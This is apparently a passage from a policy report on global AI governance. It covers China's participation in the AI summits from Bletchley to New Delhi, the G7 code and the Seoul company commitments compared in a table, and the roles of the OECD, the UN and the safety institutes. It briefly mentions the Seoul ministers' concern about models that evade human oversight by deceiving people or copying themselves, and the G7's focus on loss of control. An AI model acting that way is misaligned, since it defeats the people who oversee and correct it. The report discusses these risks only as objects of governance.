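South Korea and Britain, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, kept the Bletchley arrangement and invited China only to the ministerial meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. China attended, but MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that it was not part of the agreement. Brazil and Ireland, which both attended Bletchley, are also missing from the list of signatories, so China's absence from the list does not prove that it objected. The only Chinese participant to sign a Seoul text was the model developer Zhipu, which joined 15 other companies in making voluntary safety commitments.

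The ministers' statement was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration. In the text, which the Australian government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers recognised severe risks from models that help people to make chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. The greater detail may reflect China's absence, or the six more months that governments had had to work on the subject. Nothing published shows which passages, if any, China opposed.

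The Paris statement did not include the proposals on thresholds. France, with India as co-chair, gave most of the programme to public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture. China signed the statement, but the United States refused, as did the United Kingdom, which had hosted China at Bletchley fifteen months earlier. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. JD Vance, the US vice-president, warned the summit against excessive regulation and against working with authoritarian governments on AI.

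In New Delhi all three endorsed the declaration, which was voluntary and dealt mostly with access to AI, skills, economic growth and social benefits. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of the seven themes. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI, so the American endorsement is weak evidence that the US would accept common rules.

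### What inclusion changed

Safety became less prominent over the four summits, but China's presence does not explain the decline. Safety dominated at Bletchley, where China took part from the opening session. The agenda had already broadened by the Seoul summit in May 2024, where leaders adopted innovation and inclusivity as goals equal to safety in a session without China. By then the French had also named their meeting the "AI Action Summit". Trump won re-election almost six months later, so the first part of the shift came from the hosts' own priorities.

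The change of government in Washington explains more of what happened next. The United States endorsed every main text at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden, but refused to endorse the one in Paris under Trump. Despite Vance's warning, China's signature was probably not the obstacle, because the Trump administration endorsed a declaration alongside China a year later. Britain's refusal in Paris also followed a change of government, in July 2024, but its stated reasons, especially national security, were close to Sunak's original concerns.

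The invitation can reasonably be credited with two narrower effects. Without it, China would not have endorsed the Declaration's language on catastrophic harm, or at least not at that point and in the same text as the United States. China would also have had less reason to take part in the scientific report. Even the endorsement may have been a small concession, and the Declaration may have recorded a position China already held, since Beijing had called for human control and risk-based testing in its own initiative two weeks earlier.

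The hope that China would adopt rules it had helped to write was never fully tested. Britain included China in the general discussion but not in the testing plan, and South Korea did the same. China's refusal to sign in Seoul could mean that inclusion does not work, or only that it fails when it is partial. In October 2024, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) urged David Lammy, the foreign secretary in the new Labour government, to raise AI safety in Beijing as one of the few areas open to cooperation. By 2025 China was also promoting its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

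### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Announcing it in New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said it would focus on international law and building commonly accepted rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. The United Arab Emirates, which is due to host in 2028, will be a partner.

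The official plan, set out in the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (August 2026), is broader. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are using AI for prosperity and progress, and using it in a trustworthy, responsible and safe way. International law does not appear in the announcement, although the office says it has left the framework open enough to follow developments in AI. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the programme as the government's delegate. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in consultations beforehand.

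## Whether the G7, UK, OECD and UN efforts fragmented or complemented each other

The debate over whether to centralise AI governance predates the G7 code and the UK summit. In 2020, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, drew on the history of other international regimes to compare one central body with many separate ones. A central body would carry more political weight and spare governments the cost of sending officials to several sets of meetings, which matters most to small states. But it would probably be slow, and locking in a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They expected AI governance to stay fragmented for the time being, and recommended watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves or proved inadequate.

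### Critics and defenders

In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, written for the think tank Carnegie Europe a year after Bletchley, Csernatoni (2024) described a "mosaic" of summits, declarations and voluntary commitments whose hosts were competing to set the agenda. She suspected that much of it was for show and worried that companies would pick which of the non-binding guidelines to follow. She wanted formal mechanisms to coordinate these efforts, not a single body to replace them. Summits would deal with fast-moving, high-risk technology and press for binding treaties, the Council of Europe would handle human rights, and the UN would work on unequal access to AI.

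Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, also from 2024, is more hopeful. According to the paper, the G7, the OECD and the UN had already made considerable progress, and the summits added a network of government institutes able to test models, which the others lacked. Brookings also called the process "somewhat fragile", with an American election weeks away.

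Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, take a position between these two. They call the existing arrangements a weak "regime complex", meaning a set of institutions that have some links but work mostly separately. They think this separation does harm where governments need one authoritative text, as with general principles for AI, but not in every case. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons at the UN, for instance, need little contact with the engineers who write risk standards for businesses. Like Csernatoni, they would keep the existing bodies and coordinate them better. They doubt that governments could agree on an ambitious new institution while the United States and China treat AI as a source of competitive advantage.

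Much of this disagreement depends on things an outsider can check: whether the texts conflict or repeat each other, which countries they leave out, and whether the bodies use each other's work.

### One developer, two texts

OpenAI, for example, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and published a report on the G7 code in April 2025. The sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments agreed to publish frameworks for measuring severe risks, to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and not to deploy models that exceed them.

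Brookings compared these commitments with the code and found the code more specific on red-teaming and watermarking, while only the Seoul text includes thresholds. (Brookings calls it the OECD's code, an easy slip when one body writes a text and another runs the reporting on it.)

| | G7 code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and independent external tests, with a list of seven kinds of risk to look for | One item in a list of current best practices |
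| Watermarking | Provenance data, and tools such as watermarks for checking content | A general promise to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images |
| Risk thresholds | None; "substantial risks" has no definition | Each company sets and publishes its own |
| Named companies | None in the text | 16 signatories |

OpenAI can follow both the G7 code and the Seoul commitments without contradiction, and the two fit together fairly well. Red-teaming under the code might show that a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon. Under the Seoul commitments, the company has promised to hold back such a model unless it can reduce the risk below a set threshold. Without that threshold, the company could run the test, publish the result and release the model anyway.

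The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold, so OpenAI's may differ from a competitor's. Brookings thought the commitment could lead to a "globally harmonized approach", but the Paris summit produced no common thresholds.

The lack of conflict also offers limited reassurance, because vague texts rarely contradict each other. Roberts and colleagues give the example of fairness, a principle that every G20 member supports but that governments apply differently. In the EU, they write, applying it to facial recognition means banning the technology, while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity in the name of social stability.

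Companies have to some extent picked among the efforts, as Csernatoni feared. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu signed at Seoul, but none was among the first companies to report on the G7 code or those that pledged to report in 2026. Their choice was not clearly the easier one. Signing in Seoul took less effort than answering the OECD's questionnaire, but signatories also promised to withhold a dangerous model, which is the most demanding item in either text.

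### Repeated promises

There is much more evidence that these efforts repeated each other than that they conflicted. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, and eight more joined later. Brookings notes that these commitments, like the G7 code, covered red-teaming, watermarking and transparency reports. Canada had its own voluntary code by September. Both governments then helped write a third, similar list at the G7.

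On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting, mostly by video, at which governments and companies signed a declaration on frontier AI. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) credits the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, the G7 meeting in Évian and a UN Security Council meeting in September with laying the groundwork. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models, clearer responsibility for harm and better warning of serious incidents.

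Some of the declaration's commitments are new. The developers commit to building mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, and the governments commit to providing confidential channels for whistleblowers. Other commitments, such as the promise to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations and known risks, restate the code. The signatories also plan a public repository for evaluation results in a standard format. The OECD already publishes companies' risk management reports in one place, and it would be odd to make readers look up a company's practices on one website and its test results on another. The declaration mentions "building on existing frameworks" but does not settle how the two would fit together.

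Even the list of signatories differs between published versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and states that the text remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch version, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine governments, but lists only nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the areas that need immediate results.

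*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, the French group that compared the OECD's questionnaire with EU rules, said the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration contains no shared risk limits. Neither the code nor the Seoul commitments supplied them, so they are still missing two and a half years after ministers in Seoul planned to work on them.

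### How far the bodies use each other's work

In 2023 the links between the two tracks were mostly courtesies, and neither side's text gave the other a task.

The links have since become more practical. The OECD launched the reporting framework in February 2025, during the week of the Paris summit, where many of the companies it hoped to enlist were gathering. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said the Friends Group's discussions in Tokyo in March 2026 built on both the New Delhi summit and the G7 ministers' meeting in Canada. This may mean little more than that the same officials attend all the meetings, but even that makes it harder for the forums to work in isolation.

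The network of AI safety institutes is a stronger link. Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to create it, and the institutes first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. Kenya was the only African country among the founding members, which did not include China. Brookings called the institutes the most concrete result of the Bletchley process so far, but pointed out that they are not regulators and would need to agree on risk thresholds and a testing process. The institutes do share tools, and the British one released Inspect, its software for evaluating models, as open source so that others could use it.

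The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's institute became the AI Security Institute. At least some members kept cooperating after the name changes. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership to share information about risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

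A week later, on 20 October 2026, the G7 digital ministers met online, and the French chair issued a statement on the security of frontier AI models. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the statement from the Japanese government's provisional translation. The chair recommended using existing work, and named the institutes' network, the OECD's working party on AI governance, the Hiroshima reporting framework and several technical standards bodies. This is the clearest case so far of the G7 treating a product of the summit series as a resource for its own work.

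In the statement, the chair singled out loss of control, malicious cyber activity and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and used the term "frontier AI models" throughout. Britain had emphasised the same risks and used the same term in 2023. The summits have since moved towards access, skills and growth. If the summits initially focused on catastrophic risk and the G7 on broader guidance for companies, the two have partly swapped roles. Csernatoni's idea that each body should keep its own niche looks difficult to carry out when the hosts keep changing the priorities.

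A chair's statement also carries less weight than a declaration that every member has agreed to. The ministers discussed a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. The chair listed a new high-level group as one option for improving coordination, but the ministers did not decide to create it.

Such a group is being considered because the G7 has a coordination problem of its own. In a footnote, the chair listed four existing G7 channels for the subject: the digital working group, a cybersecurity group, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and another cyber group under the foreign ministers. A new body might connect these channels, or it might just add a fifth. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already talked to his foreign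 counterparts about setting up an organisation for AI safety.

### Countries outside both tracks

The UN's advisory body on AI, which Guterres had announced in the week before Bletchley, examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN for its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024). They included a G7 statement, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. Seven countries were party to all of the initiatives, the maximum possible, because only the seven G7 members can be party to a G7 statement. Another 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none. Their exclusion is the serious problem, since they make up well over half of the UN's members.

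Participation has widened since that count, both at the New Delhi summit and in the Friends Group, which had grown to 69 countries and the EU by August 2026, 春夏冬 reports. But most of these governments endorsed texts that others had drafted, and drafting is still fairly closed. The G7 invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the October meeting of digital ministers, but only for the item on protecting young people online. The discussion of frontier AI was limited to the G7 and the OECD.

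Every country has a seat at the UN by right. Following the advisory body's recommendations, the General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI without prescribing policy. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other participants, first held in Geneva in July 2026.

The Dialogue gives the excluded countries a forum, but little power over the companies that build frontier models. Roberts and colleagues report that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted an earlier text, its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, but less than a quarter had worked with the agency to apply its policy tools by early 2023. The scientific panel has a wider remit than Bengio's report, including AI's benefits, and its members answer to no single host government. But the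 two overlap, because both groups review much of the same research for many of the same governments.

### The division between blocs

By these tests, the G7 and British tracks duplicate each other a good deal but seldom conflict, and they increasingly use each other's work. The duplication mostly burdens officials and company lawyers. A failure of the United States and China to agree would matter more. None of the forums has produced an agreement between China, the EU and the United States. Roberts and colleagues observe that such an agreement might be enough to reduce the main risks, because so few places can develop and regulate advanced AI, leaving aside whether others would see it as legitimate.

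China now has its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, and 29 countries have signed up. In 2023 Beijing had wanted talks on a new institution to take place at the UN. The organization is separate from the UN, but China says it is open and supports the UN's work. It competes with the Friends Group for some of the same governments. At the October meeting, according to 春夏冬, Japan's minister offered to use the Friends Group to spread the G7's values and to develop trustworthy AI with countries of the global South.

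However, countries with access to American models are starting to form a distinct group. At Évian in June 2026, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). In October, the French chair said the G7 had a unique role as a place for like-minded states to coordinate on the security of these models.

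However, the United States often stands apart from its allies, so countries do not divide neatly into two blocs. When the General Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, including China and many American allies, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Stanciuc reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in Macron's meeting in November, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Of the other G7 countries, Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom are on the Dutch list of signatories, but Germany and Italy are not.

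Smaller countries have reasons to join any initiative open to them. Endorsing the Hiroshima process requires almost nothing of a government and does not stop it from joining China's organisation too. A trusted partners scheme could change that if the US made access to its models depend on staying out of Chinese initiatives, but the G7 leaders were still working out the scheme's terms in June.
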